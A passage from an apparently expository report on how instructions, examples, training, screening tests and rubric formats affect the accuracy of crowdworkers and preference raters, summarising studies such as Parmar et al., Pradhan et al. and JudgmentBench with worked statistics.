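### What fifteen raters per version can show

Wu and Quinn also tested the advice directly. They wrote eight versions of a task in which workers copied information from a picture and shortened a web address. The control version broke seven common pieces of advice, and each of the others followed just one of them:

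1. Use bullet points.
2. Define what each answer should contain.
3. Specify the format.
4. Name the tools to use.
5. Give examples.
6. Explain the criteria for accepting work.
7. Make each question answerable independently of the others.

Fifteen workers completed each version. No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy, but a difference had to reach 32 percentage points to be significant. Naming the tools made a difference of 30 points, which was not significant despite being very large for a small edit.

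Such a test would miss a real 30-point improvement in accuracy more often than not. Chance would make the measured improvement smaller than 30 points in about half of experiments, and some of the rest would still fall short of the 32-point threshold. If each worker is either right or wrong, a study needs about 250 workers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85%. With 15 workers, a non-significant result is hardly evidence that the advice is useless.

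Comparisons among the seven edited versions were slightly more informative. Workers did significantly better when the instructions named the tools or gave examples than when they only made the questions independent. Many workers had failed to shorten the web address, and these were the two edits that dealt with it. (The paper also reports a significant gap of 40 points between naming the tools and explaining the acceptance criteria, but its other figures imply a gap of at most 33 points, which would fall short of the threshold for that test.)

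The clearest result was that fewer workers accepted the task when the instructions included acceptance criteria. The share who accepted it after a preview was 45 percentage points lower than for the control. This version was 199 words long, compared with an average of about 91 for the others, and Wu and Quinn attribute the difference to length. But the additional text also explained which mistakes would lead the employer to reject the work, and that could put people off by itself.

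This self-selection also makes the accuracy comparison less reliable. If the people who accept the long version are unusually patient, their results will make its instructions look better than they are. Raters already employed on a preference project can't avoid long guidelines so easily, though they can stop reading them.

### Splitting a compound question

An author can divide a complicated criterion instead of explaining it at greater length. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, tested this with 1,185 workers on Yandex Toloka, a platform whose workers mostly come from Russian-speaking countries. The workers judged whether English documents met two conditions, such as whether an Amazon review was both negative and about a book.

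Some workers answered a single question that covered both conditions, and others answered a separate question about each. In a further version, one group judged only the first condition and another judged only the second, and the researchers combined their answers. Each document received three votes on each question. The table shows the results for collections in which about 40% of documents met both conditions:

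| Documents | One combined question | Two questions, same workers | Two questions, different workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on virtual-reality exercise games | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| Papers on inequality among older adults | 0.691 | 0.781 | 0.698 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.909 | 0.889 | 0.947 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.697 | 0.825 | 0.642 |
| Checks on other workers' answers | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.619 |

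The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of selected documents that really qualify) with recall R (the share of qualifying documents that workers selected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Asking the same workers two questions improved the result on three collections and made it slightly worse on the other two. Giving the questions to different workers clearly helped on two collections and hurt on two. Ramírez and colleagues found no clear pattern for choosing between the versions. When they reduced the share of qualifying documents to about 20%, asking the same workers two questions did better on both collections tested.

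One reason for the mixed results is that splitting a question creates more chances to make a mistake. If workers are right 85% of the time on each of two conditions, and their errors are independent, they will correctly accept a document that meets both only 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the time. The separate questions have to be much easier than the combined one to make up for this.

Workers also took longer to answer two questions on the same page, with median times of 37 to 54 seconds per document, compared with 23 to 34 seconds for one combined question. Between 50% and 73% of workers abandoned the two-question version during training, so its results come from the half or fewer who stayed.

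In several collections, workers took longer to answer one of the simple questions alone than other workers took to answer the question combining both conditions. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people who saw the combined question may have stopped as soon as one condition failed, or concentrated on the easier one. Stopping early is sensible when both conditions must hold, because a review of a kettle can't be a negative review of a book. In Nadia's rubric, raters must weigh most criteria against one another, so a rater who stops after the first weakness may miss a more serious one in the other answer.

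### Examples that raters copy

Examples can show a rater what a rule means, but they also contain details unrelated to the rule. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets that developers use to test how well AI systems understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. The researchers found the most common wording pattern in each set of examples and counted how often it recurred in the workers' questions.

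On average, about 73% of the examples shared a pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In one dataset, all the examples about the duration of events used "how long", as did 88% of the resulting test questions. In another, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and workers amplified this pattern, using it in about 59% of their questions. Adding examples may not prevent such amplification, because the five datasets where it occurred had relatively many examples.

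Some of these patterns would probably occur anyway, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. But Parmar and colleagues point out that there are other ways to ask, and that similar datasets had different patterns that matched their own instructions. More convincingly, when they collected new questions for two datasets without showing any examples, the usual pattern became much less common.

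Copying also affected the models trained on these questions. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models averaged 55.9 points on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. The gap shrank to 4 points when they trained the models on all the questions. A reward model could plausibly have the same problem if its training labels reflected an incidental pattern in the guidelines' examples.

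The evidence is less direct for preference raters, who choose between answers instead of writing them. They can't copy an example's wording into a label, but they could start choosing by an incidental feature of the examples, such as the length of the winning answers. Parmar and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Their findings are compatible with the other experiments, in which examples helped. Wu and Quinn's workers had to shorten a web address in one particular way, so copying the example gave the right result. The question writers were supposed to produce varied questions, so copying the examples worked against that goal. In preference labelling, the person writing the instructions wants raters to copy the reasoning in an example but not its subject, length or tone.

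Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random selection. For preference labels, this would also make a whole team less likely to pick up the same accidental pattern from the examples, which a majority vote can't correct.

### When detail helps

In the three studies that compared short, medium and full versions of the instructions, raters with the medium version did little or no better than raters with the shortest. The medium versions were the incomplete rules about entrances, the one-sentence definition of hate speech and the 446 words about surgical instruments. Without this comparison, the results about detail look inconsistent, because full rules and full guidelines had large effects in two experiments, while more than doubling the text had none in a third.

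A likely explanation is that detail helps when it settles the cases that raters get wrong. The incomplete rules contained more detail about ramps than the standard did, but nothing about a handrail. Raters given the definition of hate speech still had to judge what was abusive. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the two edits that addressed the workers' most common mistake worked best. Smith's corrections about kidnapping also targeted known mistakes.

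The 446-word text is harder to explain in this way, because it did describe uncommon situations. Its raters may not have read the descriptions, or may have read them but failed to recognise the situations on the screen, and Rädsch and colleagues' scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The first problem calls for shorter text or better supervision, and the second for pictures or worked examples.

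If detail helps by settling difficult cases, instruction writers should find out which cases raters get wrong and add rulings on them. These experiments don't show how many rulings are too many. Laux and colleagues' rules fitted on the screen beside every photograph, and the longest instructions about surgical instruments had 961 words. A 40-page document might contain hundreds of rulings, each useful to a rater who remembered it at the right moment, but cognitive load theory predicts that raters will remember or look up a smaller share of them as the number grows.

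The experiments also changed length and content together, so they can't show the effect of length alone. A better test for preference labelling would give two groups the same rulings, one group in a two-page document and the other in a 40-page document. Both groups would label pairs where a ruling favours one answer but raters would probably choose the other without it. If the group with the longer document did worse, the extra text would be the cause, because both groups would have had the information they needed.

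## Experiments on training, testing and consulting raters

Good instructions don't help if raters don't read them, and their author can't rule on a case she doesn't know about. Companies can also train raters, test them before the work begins, or ask them what they find unclear. Most experiments on these methods use simple labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk. Two come closer to preference labelling. In one, people compared clips from a game, and in the other, raters scored chatbots' answers with a rubric.

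### Instructions with a gate

In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether sentences stated particular facts about people, such as where they were born. Workers first took a tutorial that corrected their mistakes on practice questions, then had to pass a test before starting the real task. The researchers call this method gated instruction. Earlier projects had found that crowdworkers' labels barely improved software for extracting such facts. Liu and colleagues raised the software's F1 score from 0.40 to 0.60.

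Most requesters (the people who post tasks on crowdsourcing platforms) rely on other checks. Many mix in questions with known answers, often 10% to 30% of the total, to catch workers who aren't trying. Others hide an instruction in the text, as in the survey question about sport. *Sprout*, by Bragg, Mausam and Weld, distinguishes both methods from a gate, which tests whether workers understand the instructions and also trains them.

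Liu and colleagues combined the tutorial, feedback and screening, so their result doesn't separate the effect of what workers learned from the effect of removing people who would have done badly. Whether a sentence gives someone's birthplace also has a more definite answer than whether a reply is helpful.

### What short training can teach

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had less success with training. They asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a human or a language model. Without training, people did no better than chance on text from GPT-3. The researchers tried three short training methods: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts shown in pairs. Accuracy reached 55% at best and did not improve significantly across the three types of text.

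These people presumably understood the question but could not reliably answer it. Training can teach people a standard without giving them the knowledge to apply it. A tutorial could teach Nadia that accuracy outranks tone, but she would still need to know, or look up, that 1900 was not a leap year.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, show that people can learn an unfamiliar definition of "better". In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. People compared two short clips of play. Under one definition, called partial return, the better clip is the one that collects more points. Under another, called regret, it is the one that falls less far short of the best possible play. If the game involves no chance, a clip's regret is

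(best total possible from its start) − (points collected during it + best total possible from its end).

Suppose the goal is five moves away, so driving straight there would earn 50 − 5 = 45 points. One clip shows the vehicle driving away from the goal for three moves and collecting two coins. The other shows it driving towards the goal for three moves.

| Clip | Points collected | Best total possible from its end | Regret |
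|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, two coins | −1 | 42 | 4 |
| Towards the goal, no coins | −3 | 48 | 0 |

Partial return and regret are two definitions of which clip is better, and they can favour different clips. People trained in either definition made choices that closely matched it. Rewording the question without training helped only for some definitions in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people trained in one of the definitions didn't follow it at all in a new domain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the training and the new domain together may have been too tiring.

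People in this experiment recorded preferences between two options, as preference raters do. The researchers had fixed the points, so they could calculate which clip was better under each definition. Chatbot answers have no such points, but the failure in the new domain is still a reason not to assume that a rater who has learned a rubric on coding questions can apply it to medical ones.

### Two lay raters and a chatbot rubric

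Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested a rubric for chatbot answers on people who had no part in writing it. Their benchmark, GDB, contains 230 requests for advice. In many of them, a chatbot can fail by comforting the user instead of helping. In others, the user wants only comfort, and the failure is to offer solutions. The rubric has three scores from 0 to 3:

- **Goal:** how far the answer advances what the user asked for.
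- **Constraint:** how well it deals with any fact that makes the goal unworkable. A 62-year-old who wants to become an airline pilot, for example, needs to hear that airline pilots must retire at 65.
- **Displacement:** how far reassurance takes the place of substance. Raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and judge what is left.

Two people recruited through Prolific scored 191 answers after receiving descriptions of each score, worked examples and a comprehension check. Ariel and Laban measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

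weighted κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)²E(i, j).

Here O(i, j) is the share of answers that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Score | Lay raters with each other | Lay raters' average with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Constraint (96 answers) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
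| Displacement | 0.79 | 0.82 |

This agreement is high, but the researchers chose the 191 answers so that about half showed serious displacement. Failures are much rarer in the full set, which tends to lower kappa. The two researchers' agreement with each other on displacement was 0.82 for these 191 answers and 0.76 for all 4,134.

Extra questions in the survey give some idea of whether the raters were using the rubric or their own notion of a good answer. Their ratings of how helpful each answer was correlated at only 0.42 with the researchers' goal scores. Correlation and kappa aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the rubric changed how the raters judged. The raters also said whether the chatbot had put being nice before being useful, and their responses correlated at 0.67 and 0.62 with displacement. Ariel and Laban take this as evidence that untrained readers notice the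 same failure. But the same survey included the rubric questions, so the raters may have learned the distinction from the rubric.

Two raters are enough to show that some people outside the research team can learn the rubric from written materials, but not how many could. If a share p of similar people could learn it this well, two chosen at random would both succeed with probability p². That probability is 25% when p is one half, and it falls below 5% only when p is below about 22%. The result is compatible with most people misapplying the rubric. Ariel and Laban say that two raters can't support broad claims about raters, and that people who choose long tasks may be unusual.

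The benchmark's annotation manual also lists mistakes that came up during calibration, when raters score the same answers and compare results. They include mistaking length for substance, marking down blunt answers and letting a sympathetic opening decide the score. According to the manual, 600 words of reassurance can score 0 for the goal while 100 direct words score 3. Smith's corrections about kidnapping similarly named the wrong rule that people were likely to use.

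### Searching for ambiguous cases

Instead of waiting for raters to make such mistakes, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked workers to look for unclear cases before the labelling began. Their method has three stages, which they tested on questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?":

1. **Find.** The requester posts the draft question with one ambiguous example, such as a toy dog. Workers search the web for other pictures that the instructions don't settle, and give each a short tag, such as "robot dog". They can see what earlier workers found.
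2. **Resolve.** The requester chooses some of these pictures and marks each one yes or no.
3. **Label.** The system adds the chosen examples to the instructions, and other workers label the images. The requester checks a sample and repeats the first two stages if the labels aren't good enough.

Workers had trouble with the first stage too. In a pilot, some submitted generally ambiguous pictures, such as optical illusions, rather than pictures of something that might or might not count as a dog. With better instructions, 9 of 15 workers who worked alone found a suitable example, compared with 14 of 15 who could see examples found earlier. But the researchers expected only 4 of the 9 examples and 5 of the 14 to be useful for labelling.

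Some of the workers' examples surprised the researchers. One worker tagged a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", which is also a name for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they realised he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings, making six tasks. Nine workers labelled each image under each version of the instructions. The table gives the average accuracy across the six tasks, and the results for two tasks with an unexpected meaning:

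| Instructions | Average of six tasks | "Dog" includes wolves and foxes | "Fake dog" means a similar animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| With random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| With pictures of ambiguous cases | 85.8% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| With tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| With pictures and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Ambiguous examples helped more than random ones in most comparisons. Tags alone did better than pictures alone on all six tasks, probably because raters can't tell from a picture of a robot dog which feature matters. But with the surgical instruments, the version with pictures did best, perhaps because those raters had to recognise things by their appearance.

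Workers also applied the examples to cases they hadn't seen. In the task where "dog" included wolves, the instructions had no example of a stuffed toy, and workers given random examples labelled stuffed toys correctly 22% of the time. Workers shown pictures of other ambiguous cases, such as a robot dog marked "no", labelled stuffed toys correctly every time. Wolves and foxes were harder, and workers labelled them correctly 44% of the time with pictures and 74% with tags.

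The same task gives a real example of workers sharing a default interpretation that majority voting can't correct. With random examples, workers were right on 99% of the clear images but only 42% of the ambiguous ones, and the majority of nine workers chose the wrong answer on ambiguous images.

The researchers acted as requesters, deliberately chose some odd meanings, and included many ambiguous images among the 40 they tested, so ordinary work would benefit less. For preference labelling, raters would have to find or write pairs of answers that the rubric doesn't settle, which takes longer than an image search. Some of those pairs would also require a value judgement, as the question about the dying father does.

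### Questions, comments and warnings

In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) tested how much it matters whether the requester responds to workers. They planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. One task asked for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without saying which film. Workers could ask a question or edit the instructions, but either way they had to propose what they thought the requester meant. Some waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct their guess. Others carried on with the guess, which later workers saw as part of the task.

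| What workers could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Ask a question, with the requester replying | 63% |
| Edit the instructions, with the requester replying | 64% |
| Ask a question and continue with their own guess | 41% |
| Edit the instructions and continue with their own guess | 40% |
| Neither ask nor edit | 39% |

Letting workers settle ambiguities themselves made no significant difference, because wrong guesses misled later workers about as much as right ones helped them. The benefit depended on the requester's reply. Manam and Quinn acted as the requesters and replied within minutes, which may be hard for a company with hundreds of raters in several time zones.

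Workers can ask only about problems they notice. Bragg and colleagues' tool, Sprout, also looks for problems they miss. One group labels items using the draft instructions, and Sprout selects the items they disagree on. A second group judges whether each of these items is ambiguous. Workers who think it is propose a clarification, and those who think it has one right answer turn it into a test question with an explanation. On some items, several workers were sure there was only one right answer but disagreed about what it was. Sprout counts these items as ambiguous too, but it would probably still miss a misreading that everyone shared.

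It is less clear that Sprout leads to better instructions. Eleven people, nearly all graduate students, used Sprout for one task and sorted the items themselves for another, with 18 minutes for each. Two experts, one of them a co-author of the study, then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguity they covered. For pictures of cars, instructions written with Sprout averaged 1.2 points higher with each expert, but differences of that size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.11). For travel websites, the ratings did not differ. Bragg and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the resulting labels.

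In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues tried a simpler method. Three to seven workers attempt a draft task and leave comments, and the requester then revises it. Seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks this way. The researchers then ran the original and revised versions with randomly assigned workers. The requesters compared the results without knowing which version had produced them, and preferred those from the revised version in 51 of 82 comparisons (62%). The researchers report this as statistically significant, but their test treats the 82 choices as independent even though they came from only seven people. The interface and accessibility accounted for 49% of the workers' comments, so clearer instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

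*TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) also describes a program that checks drafts, before workers see them, for problems such as undefined abbreviations, missing units and vague quantities. Twenty people with no experience of designing crowdsourcing tasks wrote 60 drafts and judged 154 of the program's 330 warnings useful. They found 12 of 15 warnings about missing units useful, but only 1 of 14 about contradictions. After they revised their drafts, the odds of a worker answering correctly were 1.58 times as high. If accuracy had started at 50%, this would raise it to 61%.

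A program like this might flag "much" and "slightly" in OpenAI's old evaluation rule, but it couldn't determine how much is enough. It also wouldn't detect that the rules about building entrances left out a handrail. This experiment and the one on prototype tasks both compared a first draft with a second. Authors might have improved their instructions just by rereading them, so a fairer comparison would include a group who revised without comments or warnings.

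### Authors who change their minds

Consulting raters about a rubric is less straightforward if its author doesn't yet know what she wants. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for grading language model outputs and setting the grading criteria. Grading helped participants work out their criteria. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones as they graded more. The researchers call this criteria drift.

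Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but other researchers have met similar problems. Bragg and colleagues wanted every participant in their study to write instructions for the same concept of a car, but found no practical way to do so, because a full description would have given participants the instructions they were supposed to write. One participant preferred to sort the items alone first, so that workers' comments wouldn't bias her idea of the concept. Her caution seems sensible. Workers' suggestions can reveal cases the writer hadn't considered, but they can also persuade her to adopt the most common reading.

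Suppose the person who wrote Nadia's rubric defined a major error as one that the user is likely to repeat as fact. After grading 200 answers, she notices that this definition also covers a misspelled name in a bedtime story, which she considers trivial. Raters who understand her definition perfectly and apply it to such an answer will give labels she doesn't want. More training would only make them give those labels more consistently.

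Her test questions could be out of date for the same reason, so the test could reject raters who correctly applied the written rule or guessed what she would eventually prefer. It would be safer for her to grade a varied sample before writing the test, then regrade some of the same answers later without seeing her first marks. Answers she grades differently the second time don't belong in a comprehension test. If she changes a rule, the company also has to decide whether to relabel old pairs, since training on old and new labels together would mix two definitions.

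### Learning or selection

Better work after a comprehension check doesn't show that raters learned anything, because the check may only have screened out people who didn't understand the rubric. Suppose 40% of applicants understand a rubric after reading it. A test that passes all of them and 10% of the others produces a workforce in which 87% understand it (40 of every 46 who pass). A tutorial that teaches half of the others, with no test, produces a workforce in which 70% understand it. The test achieves the higher percentage by turning away more than half the applicants, without improving anyone's understanding.

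Raters can also pass a test by luck. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, and a 46% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. With ten questions and a pass mark of nine, the chance of passing on a single attempt is about 1%.

Liu and colleagues' result doesn't show how much the tutorial taught applicants or how well the test selected them. To measure both, researchers could randomly give applicants the tutorial, the test, both or neither, then have everyone label the same new pairs, including those who failed the test. Comparing all the applicants in each group would show what the tutorial taught, and comparing those who passed with those who failed would show how well the test selects.

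Other experiments provide better evidence that people can learn. Pradhan and colleagues improved accuracy by changing the examples, without making workers pass a test on them. Smith's students also judged unusual kidnappings better after hearing corrections. A check with explanations therefore probably teaches at least some people, particularly if they can try again with new questions. A single attempt without feedback can only screen out people who fail it.

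Selection may also change whose preferences a dataset contains. For example, if applicants come equally from two countries, and 80% pass in one but 50% in the other because the test relies on customs familiar in the first, the first country supplies 62% of the raters. If 70% of people in the first country and 30% in the second prefer the franker of two answers, the applicants are evenly split but the raters favour the franker answer by about 55% to 45%. Long training could have a similar effect by favouring people with time to spare, especially if it is unpaid.

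AlpacaFarm's qualification test kept the raters who agreed best with the researchers, so it may have selected for opinions as much as for understanding. This matters little when raters are checking an 80-word limit, but a great deal when they are deciding what to tell a dying father. A company could check its own test by paying some of the people it rejects to label a small sample of ordinary pairs. If their labels differed from those of the people who passed even where the guidelines leave the choice to the rater, the test would probably be selecting for opinions as well as understanding.

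## Comparisons of rubric formats

With the same criteria, a company can ask raters to choose the better answer outright, score each criterion, answer one question for each rule, or mark errors in the text. These formats require different kinds of mental work, so a rater who misapplies a criterion in one may apply it correctly in another.

### One pair in four formats

Nadia's leap-year answers make the differences easy to see: A is correct but dry, while B is charming, too long and wrong.

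In a holistic choice, Nadia records only which answer is better. She has to remember the six criteria, the priority rule and the definition on page 31, then weigh the criteria herself. There is no reminder of the priority rule on the screen if she forgets it.

In criterion scoring, the form lists the criteria and a program adds up the scores. Nadia still has to know what separates a 2 from a 3. A simple total also can't represent the priority rule. The author gave A 27 points and B 21, but B lost six points because of its length, three each on following the request and concision. If B had kept to 80 words and scored 5 on both, the answers would have tied at 27, even though B would still contain a major error.

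A form with one question per rule might include "Does this answer make a false claim that the user is likely to repeat as fact?" The question contains the definition, so Nadia doesn't have to remember it. She also doesn't have to weigh one rule against another, but the rubric's author must decide in advance which answer wins if each breaks a different rule. Nadia still needs to know or look up the rule about 1900, and she can't report a fault that the author didn't think of.

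In error marking, Nadia highlights the false sentence as a major error and perhaps part of the story as a minor one. Having to point to a passage should make it harder for her to mark A down just because it bored her. But she would have no obvious passage to highlight for a cold tone or missing information. A common formula in machine translation subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so B would score −6 if she marked both. Six trivial errors in A would produce a tie, which again violates the priority rule.

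| Format | What Nadia has to remember | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic choice | Every criterion and how they rank | Which answer is better overall |
| Criterion scoring | What each score means on each criterion | How good each answer is in six respects |
| One question per rule | Very little, if the question includes the definition | Whether an answer breaks the rule |
| Error marking | What counts as an error, and as a major one | Where each error is and how serious it is |

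### Lawyers who chose and lawyers who scored

The most direct comparison of choosing with scoring is *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work. Yang, Chen and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience and used 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share sale.

To get a standard of quality that didn't depend on either format, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, do each task at three levels. The prompt set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one text.

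For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level. On half the tasks, lawyers compared the three versions in pairs and had to choose a winner each time. On the others, they scored each version with Harvey's rubric for that task. These rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria, some of which subtracted points for faults such as invented facts. Lawyers alternated between the formats and never did the same task in both.

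| Result | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that ranked good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of individual comparisons that favoured the higher-level version, with tied rubric scores counted as half a win. For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, ranked the three levels and compared that ranking with the intended one. With three levels and no ties, the formula is

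ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4,

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and its actual rank. The intended order scores 1, an order with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0, so the pooled rubric scores ranked the levels only slightly better than chance.

The win rate of 66.9% and the correlation of 0.908 describe the same choices, but the correlation looks much stronger because it pools them. Lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, because more scores only give a more precise estimate of what the rubric rewards.

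Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the versions one criterion at a time. In about three quarters of these comparisons, both versions earned the same points. The excellent version earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. Removing the penalties made little difference. Total scores covered the whole range, so the problem wasn't that nearly every version got full marks. A list of required points gives two memos the same score if both include them, even if one explains them much better.

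The lawyers may have applied the criteria much as Harvey intended and still missed the differences that the researchers had tried to create, so the low correlation doesn't mean that they misunderstood the rubrics. Several lawyers scored the same version in only 206 cases, and their agreement in those cases was moderate, at 0.442.

### Prompted quality and supplied rubrics

The answer key in this experiment is the level of nuance a language model was asked to produce, which isn't necessarily the level it produced. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the variation realistic. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to compare the excellent and good versions, it preferred the excellent one only 69 times out of 100. They had chosen subtle differences so that the pairwise task wouldn't be too easy.

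The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together. An overall choice is easiest when one answer is better in every respect, because the rater doesn't have to decide what matters most. Nadia's pair is harder, since B is friendlier but wrong. Yang and colleagues mixed the levels and found a similar advantage for pairwise choices, but only with a language model as the judge. The prompts may also have left stylistic traces that lawyers could recognise without assessing the legal analysis.

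Harvey wrote its rubrics for its own benchmark, not to separate these three levels. In five of the rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities, but most of those 67 were about completeness. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might do better. Their experiment is good evidence that an expert's rubric can fail to separate answers of different quality, but weaker evidence that criterion scoring usually fails to do so.

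Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level version 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years chose it 55.7% of the time. The most senior lawyers may have been less careful or disagreed with the researchers' idea of quality. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could also reflect a few individuals.

### How much of the advantage came from length

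In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level version was longer. The lawyers can't have chosen by length alone, or they would have picked the higher-level version 99.3% of the time. But length could still have influenced many of their choices.

To test this, 12 of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The researchers kept the excellent version in each pair but replaced the weaker one, which had been shorter, with a new weaker version that was longer by about the same amount. For example, if the excellent version had 1,000 words and the original weaker one had 700, the new one would have about 1,300. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent version in 70.3% of these pairs. After the change, they chose it in 43.7%.

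The researchers divided the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points above chance. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent version as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. But a longer version may contain extra analysis that a lawyer has good reason to value, and the calculation would count that improvement as an effect of length. If the model only added padding, the new version may have been worse than the old one, and the estimate would be too low. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't measure bias, because covering exceptions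 and competing arguments takes words.

The model implies a win rate of 57.0% if length favoured neither version. A majority of 17 independent lawyers would then be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. Some of the rank correlation may therefore come from the lawyers' shared tendency to choose longer documents by default. The 57.0% is also fairly close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two aren't directly comparable because the lawyers didn't score the lengthened versions with the rubrics.

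At the median speeds, a lawyer could make about 31 choices in an hour but only 12 or 13 rubric assessments. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the extra speed of choices may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer version.

### Confident answers and separate questions about accuracy

An overall score can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to give 900 outputs, including summaries and how-to guides, an overall score from 1 to 5. Other crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less.

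Asking about accuracy separately would reveal more of these errors, but raters' answers to separate questions also reflected their overall impressions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output written for a different prompt. A description of a kettle is just as accurate if the user asked about a lamp, and the instructions told raters to judge facts without regard to the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and contradictions in these outputs. As with the examiners' halo effects, a bad impression seems to have affected how raters judged qualities they were supposed to assess separately.

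In another experiment, the researchers told language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

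The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels aren't an independent standard. The results still fit Kahneman and Frederick's account of question substitution. A separate accuracy score wouldn't help Nadia if she based it on B's confident tone, so she would need a format that made her check a claim.

### The same raters in two formats

People can also contradict themselves when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. They had 33 computer science students rate individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compare the same answers in pairs and either choose one or state no preference.

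Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, including their strength. But a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice (the first answer, the second or neither) only 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. In the remaining 12%, the student preferred one answer in one format and the other answer in the other format. The pairs of answers that strongly divided students were also mostly different in the two formats.

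Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always repeat their own labels even in the same format. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their results can't show which format leads raters to apply a rubric more accurately. The results are still a reason not to treat similar agreement as proof that two formats measure the same thing.

Asking raters for a fuller ranking may make their comparisons less reliable. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters chose the best of five summaries, and their agreement (average kappa) was 0.59. When they could instead rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, agreement on the top choice was 0.46. However, the ranking screen was new to them, and they had used the old one for at least six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over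 the last 100 items, so the pilot can't separate the effect of ranking from that of unfamiliarity. The effect of ranking matters because OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time.

The new screen let raters highlight words in the summaries. All six said this was useful, although one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters may praise a tool to protect their jobs, which is a good reason to watch how raters use a format as well as ask whether they like it.

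### One rule at a time

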